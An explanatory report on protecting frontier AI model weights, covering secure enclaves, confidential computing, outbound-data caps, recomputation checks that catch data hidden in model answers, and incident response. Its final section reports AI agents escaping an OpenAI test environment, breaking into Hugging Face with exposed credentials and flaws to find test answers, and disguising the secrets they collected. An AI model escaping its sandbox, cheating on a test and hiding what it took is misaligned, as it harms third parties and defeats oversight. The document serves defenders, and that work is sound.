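Only software inside a **weight enclave** can read the weights directly, so training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) happen there. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send the model requests and receive answers. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can therefore query the model but cannot open the weight files. A hardware limit on outgoing data also makes it much harder to copy the weights out.

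Each enclave must sit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the limit travels on encrypted drives. These rules may prevent developers from training one model across several sites, or force them to carry updates between buildings once a day. This is burdensome because companies are moving towards training across sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft linking distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together.

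Staff can reach the SL5 network only from rooms that follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, so they cannot work from home. The rooms have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and normally no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Shielded racks around the enclave machines must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

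Repairs get slower too, because technicians without the highest clearance need a continuous escort. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians would need escorts often.

Only signed code may run in an enclave. After code passes testing and review, the developer signs it by attaching a cryptographic mark that stops matching if anyone changes the code. An intruder who gets into the enclave therefore cannot simply run a tool that copies the weights.

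The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclave. Researchers would probably mind this rule most, because they usually work by trying a line of code, looking at the result and trying another. Thiergart and colleagues soften the rule by letting people and AI models run unreviewed experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments with few permissions.

Each accelerator in an enclave keeps its encryption keys in a part of the chip that the rest of the server cannot read. A server administrator cannot copy the keys, and stolen encrypted files are useless without them. This has little effect on researchers' daily work, but the developer has to buy suitable chips and plan for chips that break with their keys inside.

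**Two-party authorisation.** The developer decides which sensitive actions need approval from two authorised people. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a custodian, someone with the highest staff clearance. The developer can enforce the rule cryptographically by giving each person part of a secret, so that neither can act alone.

In the earlier example, an attacker who needed two of the 30 people instead of one would have a chance of about 0.04 per cent a year:

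1 − 0.999³⁰ − 30 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁹ ≈ 0.0004.

The real benefit is smaller because the chances are not independent. One flaw in the company's laptops could expose both people, and an approver may click "yes" to everything a trusted colleague sends. The approver needs to see exactly what will run and have time to read it. Requiring approval also makes researchers wait, especially if the few custodians are asleep or on holiday.

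**Staff vetting has five tiers.** The developer gives every job a sensitivity level from 1, for ordinary company access, to 5, for custodians. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At level 3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4, they must also give notice of travel, and the developer interviews them and their referees. The developer intensively monitors custodians' work on restricted systems and places restrictions on them after they leave. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

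Vetting is meant to catch people whom a state has planted or could pressure, but a company cannot see intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later version of the rule, lets a company either enter a formal partnership that relies on government investigations or use its own five tiers of vetting. The partnership gives stronger assurance but may need new laws.

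Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that in a presidential memorandum of June 2026 the US government told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. According to the same article, officials had also considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, but companies objected and the idea was left out of that month's executive order. Such a ban would exclude many trusted researchers and would not protect against citizens who take bribes.

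Nobody has shown that a developer can do competitive research under all these rules. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, the profile of the task force's chief executive at the research programme MATS, her team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. Those trials should give a better idea of the delays than the draft can.

Organisations with less dangerous models have less strict options. In June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 033, a specification for computing platforms that run AI. The specification bans remote logins to the "root" account, which has full control of a system, and limits users to the access they need, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). It also calls for separating customers who share accelerators and tying decryption to particular hardware. A hospital that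 hosts its own model could ask its supplier for all of these measures now.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit. But a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine could then read them from memory. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are still too slow for large models.

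Confidential computing deals with this by creating a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's own operating system cannot look into. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can use one to run a model. A typical sequence goes like this:

1. As the machine starts, security hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, from the firmware to the program that will run the model.
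2. The processor sets up the protected area, encrypts its memory and turns off the debugging tools that could look inside.
3. The hardware signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key of its own. The signed list is called an attestation.
4. A separate key service, which guards the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key service releases the key in a form that only the protected area can use.
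6. The encrypted weights enter the protected area, and the software decrypts them there.

If an intruder has changed the model-serving program, its fingerprint will be different and the key service will refuse. The weights then stay encrypted.

Large models run mainly on accelerators, so the protection has to cover those chips too. In the safer arrangement, the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, and the rest of the server only passes along data it cannot read. Otherwise, a protected area on the main processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator, so an attacker has two protected areas to target.

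An attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is safe, so an approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass. For this reason, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include a code audit as well as a signature. RAND also wants protection against physical attack, and wants the key created and kept inside the protected area.

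Confidential computing could ease the conflict between secrecy and availability by letting a developer put a standby copy of its model in a cloud company's data centre, or even a hospital's, without giving the host the weights. But the key service becomes a new point of failure. A routine firmware update changes the fingerprints, and if nobody has added the new ones to the approved list, the standby server will not start the model when the hospital needs it.

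### What current accelerators cannot do

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercially available accelerators fall short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory separation and code checking both depend on the main processor's protected area, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection also weakens the accelerator's. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory and refuse the server's requests, even if an intruder fully controls the server.

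Current chips also have no defence against an attacker who combines permitted operations. Even if each operation is harmless and correctly signed, a hostile server could run them in an order that moves data out. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences, an approach researchers tried in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Developers could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. Merging them needs no help from the chipmaker, but it makes the software harder to write.

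Commercial chipmakers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. This exclusion has mattered more since 2025, when university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to intercept data moving between the processor and its memory and recover secrets from protected areas. In some of this work, they obtained keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make a compromised machine pass as a trusted one, and the key service would then release the key to the weights.

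Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders and curious administrators. It is much weaker against whoever controls the building, so a standby copy in a hospital basement also needs guards, locks and cameras. Chips with stronger protections will take years, because manufacturers have to design those protections in before production starts. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to put the requirements into purchase contracts early and to test a sample of chips on delivery.

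### One engineer's experiment

Suppose an engineer at a developer with SL5 controls wants to find out why a model sometimes gives wrong drug doses. She plans to record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. This requires direct access to the weights, so the experiment has to run in an enclave.

She goes to a shielded office, writes her code on the SL5 network and tries it on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave. When it works, she submits it for testing and review. Her code would save 10,000 numbers for each of 10 million tokens, at 2 bytes per number:

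10⁴ × 10⁷ × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹¹ bytes = 200 gigabytes.

The reviewer objects because the file is a tenth of the size of a two-terabyte model, and nobody could easily check that it contained only activations. The engineer changes the code to calculate averages inside the enclave and export those, which take up about 20 kilobytes. The reviewer approves the new version and the developer signs it.

Next she requests permission to run it, specifying the model version, the code's fingerprint, the output size and an expiry time. A colleague and a custodian both approve. The accelerators check the code's signature, the key service checks the accelerators' attestation, and the job starts.

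Two hours later the job crashes because the large model arranges its data slightly differently from the small one. On an ordinary research cluster she would log in and fix the mistake in a minute. Here she reads the error report, changes one line and goes back to the reviewer for a new signature, because the old one doesn't cover the change. The second attempt works. The next morning, someone on the security team checks that the logged reads match the approved job.

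The controls have delayed the researcher by perhaps two days. If she had been working for a foreign intelligence service, she would have needed to hide the theft from a reviewer and a custodian and fit the stolen data into 20 kilobytes. A developer can reduce the delay without weakening the controls by keeping a library of approved experiments in which researchers change only a few settings.

### How the controls fail

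Contractors are a common weak point. Mythos Preview, for example, was used without authorisation through a contractor's access. Outside evaluators create similar risks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to list dangers including stolen logins, accidental exposure and access that lasts too long. They distinguish evaluators who only send questions to a model from those who see some of its internal workings or the weights themselves. A contractor or evaluator should get the lowest level of access the job requires, through an account that belongs to one named person and expires on a set date. If the work overruns, someone should have to renew the access.

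An attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights can bypass even very good protection elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that confidential computing protects the weights only while the model runs, and that an insecure backup can still expose them. People also make new copies after the first inventory, often for good reasons, such as saving a checkpoint before a risky change. The developer should repeat the search on a schedule and give every new copy an owner and a deletion date at creation.

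Two-party authorisation can delay the response to an emergency. If a model that supports ambulance dispatch stops at three in the morning and the second approver does not answer, the engineer on duty will want a way round the rule. NIST's control catalogue tells organisations to consider this risk wherever public safety may need an immediate response. The developer can prepare by setting different approval rules for different actions. Restarting a server or switching to a standby rarely requires anyone to read the weights, so one person can have permission to do either alone. Exporting weights can wait for the second approver, even during an outage. Any emergency permission should alert the security team at once and expire within hours so that it does not become permanent access.

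Management controllers are easy to overlook because they are separate from the system most staff use. Each server has one, a small computer that lets administrators restart the machine, update its firmware and change how it starts, even when the main system is off. Guo and Tomlinson cite flaws that leaked passwords or gave attackers full remote control of the controller, from which they could reach the server. An intruder who gets in this way bypasses the list of people allowed to read the weights. The controllers therefore need their own isolated network and short list of administrators, with two-party authorisation for firmware changes. Attestation provides a second check. If an intruder alters the firmware, the fingerprints should no longer match at the next start, and the key service will keep the weights locked.

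## Limiting how fast weights could leave the data centre

An intruder who gets past the access controls still has to move the weights out of the data centre. A developer can make that very slow with an **egress cap**, an enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Egress caps suit frontier models because the weights are much larger than the text the models output.

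### Why a cap works against an unnoticed intruder

A cap on how much data a network can send out limits theft without having to recognise an attack first, as most security tools must. If the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls every server on the network still cannot take more than that each day, even if nobody ever notices the break-in. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed the idea in 2024. A cap would do little to protect most secrets, because a company's source code or a dissident's emails are small enough to send out under almost any limit.

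Anthropic was using caps by May 2025, when it introduced a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company limits the rate of outbound traffic, and its security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic wanted to lower the limits further and expected to reach a point where even an intruder who had taken over much of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. In its fuller report on ASL-3, Anthropic listed the caps among its measures against non-state attackers, so it was not claiming that they would stop an intelligence agency.

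In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues put the cap in hardware at the edge of each weight enclave. An intruder who takes over the network equipment might be able to raise a network-level limit like Anthropic's. Under the draft, each developer sets its own cap based on its model's size and the attackers it expects.

The hardware cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they are not, Thiergart and colleagues say, the developer needs other controls. They also suggest ways to keep the outputs small. The developer can move programs that need a lot of data into the enclave, so the data never crosses the boundary. It can strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out totals instead of raw results. A model in the enclave can also write only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside then carries out.

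### Sizing the cap

A developer can estimate how long a theft would take:

days to copy = effective model size ÷ (daily outbound data × share usable covertly)

The effective size is the size of the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want. The daily outbound data should include traffic from every site that holds the model, because a thief could take a different part from each. The usable share is the fraction of that traffic in which a thief could hide stolen data without making the traffic look abnormal. If nobody inspects the traffic, the developer should assume this share is 100 per cent.

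Attackers can compress the weights before sending them out, so the amount of data they need to move can be much smaller than the file on disk. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold with little loss of performance. They also extrapolated that bigger models could be compressed further, but didn't fully evaluate this. A frontier model might not shrink as much, but 16 is a sensible figure for planning. That figure is for weights stored at 16 bits per parameter, so a model already stored at 8 bits would shrink only about 8-fold.

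Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes one terabyte. The developer wants a theft to take at least a year, and it assumes the worst, that a thief could use all the outbound traffic. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap has to be

10¹² bytes ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 32,000 bytes per second, or 32 kB/s.

If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the cap would have to fall from 32 kB/s to 2 kB/s. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives 10 pages of text a day, or about 30 kB. If demand were spread evenly over the day, 32 kB/s would serve about 90,000 people and 2 kB/s fewer than 6,000. The lower cap may be enough for a developer's own researchers, but far too little for a popular public service.

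Now suppose the same model serves the public and sends out 4 MB/s, or about 346 gigabytes a day. Suppose also that the developer inspects the traffic closely enough that a thief could use only 1 per cent of it, or 3.5 gigabytes a day. Copying the full weights would then take about 289 days, and copying the shrunken version about 18.

How much those days are worth depends on whether anyone is likely to notice. If the developer has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of escaping notice for *d* days is

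(1 − *p*)ᵈ.

| Daily chance of detection | Full weights, 289 days | Shrunken weights, 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% chance of escaping notice | 98% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% |
| 15% | Almost none | 5% |

With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the developer would probably catch someone copying the full weights but probably miss someone copying the compressed weights. To be as likely to catch the second thief, it would need to raise the daily chance to about 15 per cent. Brown and colleagues use 0.1 per cent in their calculations, reasoning that a careful thief would keep the risk low.

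The formula treats *p* as fixed, although a thief who copies faster is presumably easier to spot, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A developer also cannot learn *p* from thefts it never noticed. At best, it can estimate *p* by having its own testers try to send out dummy weights and counting how often, and how soon, the security team catches them. The NIST control on which the SL5 draft bases its cap calls for regular tests of this kind.

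### Checking answers against recomputation

Halving the share of traffic that a thief can use slows theft as much as halving the cap, without affecting customers. Simple filters look for long strings of numbers or improbable wording, but a careful intruder can hide data in text that reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stronger check.

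A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer running the same model on the same request with the same seed should produce almost the same answer, though small rounding differences between runs can occasionally change a token. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out differently without any tampering.

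The developer logs every request, answer and seed. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model recomputes a random sample of answers and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced. An intruder who alters answers to carry stolen data will trigger the check unless they change only the few tokens that could have varied without tampering.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing one, because the server can process the finished text in a single pass. The server also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If the security team needs to see 100 such answers to be sure, the sample has to be about 12,500.

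Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic without being detected. They calculate that this would slow a theft at least 200-fold, so copying a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The gain is 200-fold if an intruder could otherwise use all of the traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that an intruder can use about a tenth of ordinary text, which makes the gain 20-fold. In the 4 MB/s example, where the usable share was already 1 per cent, the gain is twofold. But a developer needs some evidence before it can put 1 per cent into the formula, and a check like this one is a way to get it.

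The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Out of a million honest tokens, the check would wrongly flag 10,000 at the first rate and 100 at the second. A developer should measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding how many people it needs to follow up the alarms.

The check also works only if the intruder has not compromised certain other systems. The log must be complete and impossible to alter, and the intruder must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will recompute. The checking server must also be uncompromised. Since it holds another copy of the weights, it needs as much protection as the servers it checks. But it only has to send out verdicts, so the developer can set a very low limit on its outgoing data.

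The experiments used ordinary token-by-token generation. Many live services use a faster method, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to verify, and Rinberg and colleagues expect that the check would need some changes to work with this method. By default, the check detects hidden data only after it has left the data centre. A developer could hold back every answer until it passes, but customers would wait longer.

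### Shrinking the text that has to leave

A developer can set a lower cap on outgoing data if it compresses the model's answers before they leave. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026) reports three ways to compress answers. The work used Anthropic's Claude models, with Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one.

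| Method | Size compared with the original answer | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compression, using a language model tuned to the topic | About 9% | The original text |
| The large model rewrites its answer briefly, then software compresses it | 3% to 4% | A shorter version |
| The large model answers ten yes/no questions from a small model | 0.06% to 0.4% | Text written by the small model |

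With the question method, a small model outside the protected network tries to solve a problem and then asks ten yes/no questions about its own attempt. The large model answers from inside the network, so only ten bits have to leave, and the small model then revises its solution. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, this fixed between 23 and 72 per cent on easier tests and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable models could communicate only in this way, with a less capable model writing everything that customers read.

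It is too early to rely on the question method. The researchers let Opus see the correct solutions while it answered, which would be impossible in a live service. On the easier tests, most of the improvement came from Haiku re-examining its own work. On algebra problems, for example, Haiku fixed 28.6 per cent of its mistakes when it answered its own questions and 27.5 per cent when Opus answered them. All the tests were in mathematics, science, coding and similar subjects with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work for advice or open-ended writing.

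The other two methods are closer to practical use, but each has a drawback. Exact compression requires the computers at both ends to calculate identical probabilities, because a tiny rounding difference can garble the rest of a message. Rewriting can omit important information. For example, a shortened version of a clinical assistant's answer about a drug might leave out a warning for patients with kidney disease. A developer that rewrites answers should tell its safety-critical customers and let them opt out.

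In the 4 MB/s example, a thief who could use all the traffic would copy the full weights in about three days. If the developer compressed the text to 9 per cent of its size and lowered the cap to match, the same theft would take about a month. This lowers the most a thief could take, but exact compression preserves every word of an answer, including any data an intruder has hidden in the choice of words. The developer therefore still needs recomputation to find hidden messages.

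### Marking each copy of the weights

If a model leaks anyway, the developer will want to know which copy it came from. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where the developer made a copy. The mark holds 128 bits, and an NVIDIA A100 chip can compute it in a tenth of a second. It remained readable after a small amount of further training (1.2 million tokens). The researchers marked a single layer and did not test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

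Watermarks do not slow a theft, and the developer can read one only after obtaining the stolen weights. That could happen if somebody posts the model online or the police seize a server, but it is unlikely if an intelligence agency keeps the model to itself. Watermarks take so few resources to add that a developer still has little reason not to use them. Each marked copy will have a different fingerprint, so the developer must record every fingerprint in its inventory, or later searches for stray copies will miss the unrecorded ones.

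Two other changes to the weights looked less useful. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also tried changing the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. But they found an easy way to make a stolen layer usable again, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

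### Where caps fail

**Video output.** The SL5 draft's assumption that outputs are small holds for text but not for video. Brown and colleagues estimated the traffic for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and a thief who collects hidden data through 200,000 fake customer accounts and can use a tenth of what they receive. Their figures imply these copying times:

| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights shrunk 16-fold |
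|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 375 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

A cap that allows this much video gives the language model's weights almost no protection. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that generate speech and images, so that only text crosses the connection between them. The developer can then put a tight cap on that connection. The video model's weights would still be on servers with a fast link to the outside.

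**Distributed training.** When several data centres train one model together, they have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. A cap high enough to allow these updates would also allow the weights to leave, which is why the SL5 rules on enclaves so tightly restrict this kind of training. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even doubly encrypted links between sites could be made secure against a state.

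**Removable media.** Someone could carry the weights out of the building instead of sending them over the internet, as Adam Karvonen noted in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024). A portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. A strict cap on network transfers can make this problem worse, because staff then have to use drives for every large transfer. At 32 kB/s, for example, sending a new model of that size to a standby site over the network would take about a year. The developer should therefore number and encrypt the drives, send the keys separately, and check that each drive arrives.

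The published calculations leave out insiders, both those who can walk into the data centre and plug in a drive and those who control the cap. An engineer could raise the cap for a colluding thief, or raise it for an urgent job and forget to lower it. Any increase should need two-party authorisation and expire like any other emergency permission.

A cap can also interrupt the service it protects. If demand jumps during a major emergency, the model may reach its limit just when hospitals and dispatchers need it most. An attacker could cause the same problem by requesting huge numbers of long answers. Raising the cap in a hurry would give a waiting thief the bandwidth to copy the weights. It is safer to reserve part of the allowance for safety-critical customers in advance and make everyone else wait when traffic is heavy.

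## Responding when an intruder reaches a model developer

A developer needs a written plan for when an alarm suggests that someone has got past its controls. NIST's general advice is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). They tell organisations to define in advance what counts as an incident, consider naming a lead for each one, and rank incidents by factors such as the importance of the asset, the stage the attack has reached and the chance of recovery. They leave out detailed procedures, which change too often and vary too much between organisations for one document, so a developer has to write its own.

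A single unexplained read of a weight file ranks above ransomware on the payroll system, even though the ransomware may look far more urgent. The developer can rebuild the payroll system but cannot recover from the theft of its weights.

Responders also have very little time to stop the theft of weights. The one-terabyte model in the last section might shrink to about 63 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy out the smaller version in 50 seconds and the full one in about 13 minutes, before an engineer could wake up and log in. Under a cap of 4 MB/s, the smaller version would take at least 4.3 hours. The cap therefore determines how long the response team has to stop the transfer, and the developer should check that the team can do so in that time on a Sunday night.

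### The steps, and who decides each one

The developer should name the decision-makers, and a deputy for each, before anything happens. This is one reasonable arrangement:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the alarm | Security engineer on duty |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Incident lead |
| 3. Stop outbound transfers | Security engineer on duty, alone |
| 4. Isolate the affected zone | Incident lead, after warning the managers of safety-critical services |
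| 5. Revoke credentials and keys | Head of security, with two custodians for keys to the weights |
| 6. Establish whether anyone read or copied the weights | Lead investigator, with the head of security reviewing the finding |
| 7. Notify | Chief executive, on legal advice |
| 8. Decide what stays offline | Chief executive, advised by the heads of security and safety |

The engineer checks an alarm by comparing it with approved jobs and known false alarms. If the engineer cannot explain the alarm within a set time limit, the team should treat it as real.

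Steps 2 and 3 should happen almost together, since nobody should wait for a disk to copy while an intruder may be transferring weights out. Cutting the network connection stops the transfer. Cutting the power would too, but it would also erase the machine's memory, which may hold the best evidence. A saved copy of a weight server's memory can contain the weights. If it does, it needs the same protection as any other copy of them, and the developer should think hard before giving it to an outside forensics firm. If the server uses confidential computing, investigators may be unable to read its protected memory and have to rely on logs stored elsewhere.

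Isolating a zone can stop a service that a hospital or dispatcher is using. The incident lead should warn them first if that takes only a minute or two, but should not wait for their permission while a transfer is under way.

The team should use machines the intruder has not touched to replace credentials, or the intruder may collect the new ones. It also has to replace the signing keys that systems use to issue new logins, because an intruder with a signing key can keep making valid credentials after the team has cancelled all the old ones. Changing the encryption keys on the weights protects the copies the developer still has, but not a copy the intruder has already decrypted.

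To find out whether the weights left, investigators compare the log of reads with approved jobs and then calculate how much data could have gone out. Suppose the intruder was inside for 12 days. At 32 kB/s, the most that could have left is

32,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds × 12 days ≈ 33 gigabytes.

That is about half the size of the shrunken model, so the investigators can rule out a complete copy over the network, provided the cap held and a thief could not compress the weights much further. At 4 MB/s, the limit is about 4 terabytes, so the investigators cannot rule out a theft and should say so in their report. "We found no evidence of copying" is ambiguous, because it can mean that complete logs showed no copying or that there were hardly any logs.

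The developer should notify the cloud host, the authorities and any customer whose service or data the intruder may have affected. Some laws set deadlines for these notices. Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to give outsiders a way to report attacks coming from the organisation's own systems, and to take those reports seriously.

A system should stay offline until the team knows how the intruder got in, has removed every means of return it can find, and has checked what the intruder could have altered. Someone senior should decide when to bring the system back online because the engineers will be under pressure to restart training and serve customers.

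### Cutting the intruder off, or watching

Nelson and colleagues tell responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. Watching first can help because an intruder may have several ways in, and a team that closes the one it has found may leave the others open and make the intruder more careful.

The team can compare the two options by the chance that each ends in the loss of the weights. Let *q* be the chance that the intruder finishes copying them while the team watches. Let *a* be the chance that the intruder comes back later and takes them if the team cuts the connection at once, and *b* the same chance if it watches first. Watching is safer only if

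*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b* < *a*.

Suppose that watching the intruder for a day before cutting the connection would reduce the chance of a successful return from 8 per cent to 3 per cent (these figures are invented). If the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of finishing the copy of the weights that day, watching carries a total risk of 12.7 per cent, so cutting the connection immediately is safer. If a tight limit on outbound data reduces that 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the total risk falls to about 3.5 per cent and watching is safer.

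Nobody will know these probabilities during an incident, so the team should by default cut the connection whenever the intruder has a route to the weights or may soon find one. If it cuts the connection too early, it loses some information and some hours of service, but it can still study the evidence it saved, rebuild every machine in the zone as if the intruder had reached it, and reconnect later. The intruder may steal the weights if the team watches for too long, and the team cannot get them back.

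Watching the intruder makes more sense when they are in a system with no path to the weights, such as office email. A team can also block all traffic out of the weight enclave while watching the intruder elsewhere, although the intruder may notice the block.

### Once the weights are gone

A developer that knows its weights were stolen, or cannot rule out theft, can try to trace them. If a copy of the model turns up, a watermark may identify it. The developer can also query suspicious online services and compare their answers with its model's, and ask cloud companies to look for customers running the model.

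Legal action is useful against people and companies a court can reach. A judge can order a website to remove stolen weights or a competitor to stop using them, and prosecutors can charge an employee who sold them. Court orders and criminal charges are unlikely to have much effect on a foreign intelligence agency.

Warning the people exposed to misuse may do more good. If the model is skilled at finding software flaws, they include software makers and the operators of hospitals, power grids and government systems. Such a warning could follow *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, which told public bodies that models like Mythos may leave them less time to find and fix weaknesses. It advised them to secure administrators' accounts immediately, and to speed up urgent software fixes and divide their networks within 30 to 90 days. The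 developer could also give trusted defenders access to the stolen model, so they can look for the same flaws the thief would.

If the weights are stolen, the developer has to revise any safety assessment that relied on refusals, classifiers or account bans, because it no longer holds for the stolen copy. The live service is less safe too, because the thief can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's refusals and then try them on the public version. The developer may need to strengthen its classifiers, which the thief does not have, or replace the model early.

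Once an intruder has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, update it or see who is using it. If the developer pays a ransom, it gets only a promise to delete the files, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

### OpenAI in 2023 and Mythos Preview in 2026

Three incidents give some evidence of how companies respond, although none is a reported theft of frontier weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. According to Carrier Management (2024), which relayed a New York Times report based on two unnamed sources, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models.

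OpenAI executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only from a newspaper report in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI did not alert the FBI and that the intruder was not thought to have links to a foreign government. A company is badly placed to judge on its own whether an intruder has such links. The breach also shows why a response team needs a way to communicate outside the company's normal systems, where an intruder may be reading its messages.

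The second case involved Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what earlier leaks had revealed about Anthropic's practices.

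Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment, The Next Web reported. On 23 April, Fortune still described the group as having access. By 28 April, Anthropic had said the access was revoked, according to CAL-CSIC. The group had therefore used a restricted model for at least a week. Anthropic could end that use by closing an account, but this would not have helped if the group had copied the weights.

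### The breach of Hugging Face, from the victim's side

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI. They used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter part of Hugging Face's production systems. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers.

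Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected the agents but did not trigger a fast response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian technology company, says that several tools raised alerts, but their priority stayed too low and nobody connected them during the attack. The agents' recorded activity began on 9 July, continued through a weekend, and ended on 13 July after the security team cut network access. The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits AI-assisted monitoring with connecting the signals and exposing the breach. Both accounts can be true, since the monitoring may have connected the signals days late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

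To contain the breach, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The precaution was wise because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs missed three-quarters of the secrets the agents had collected, which they had disguised. The company also hired forensic specialists, told the police and published its account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

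noze reports that investigators used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database, and that published software still matched its expected fingerprints. The agents had reached five datasets containing test answers. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

The logs held more than 17,000 recorded events, so reading them by hand would have taken days. Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

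Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. It says the analysis then took hours, and that no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems. Safeguards on American models had thus led an American company to respond to an incident with a model from Z.ai, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it, but it did not argue for removing the safeguards.

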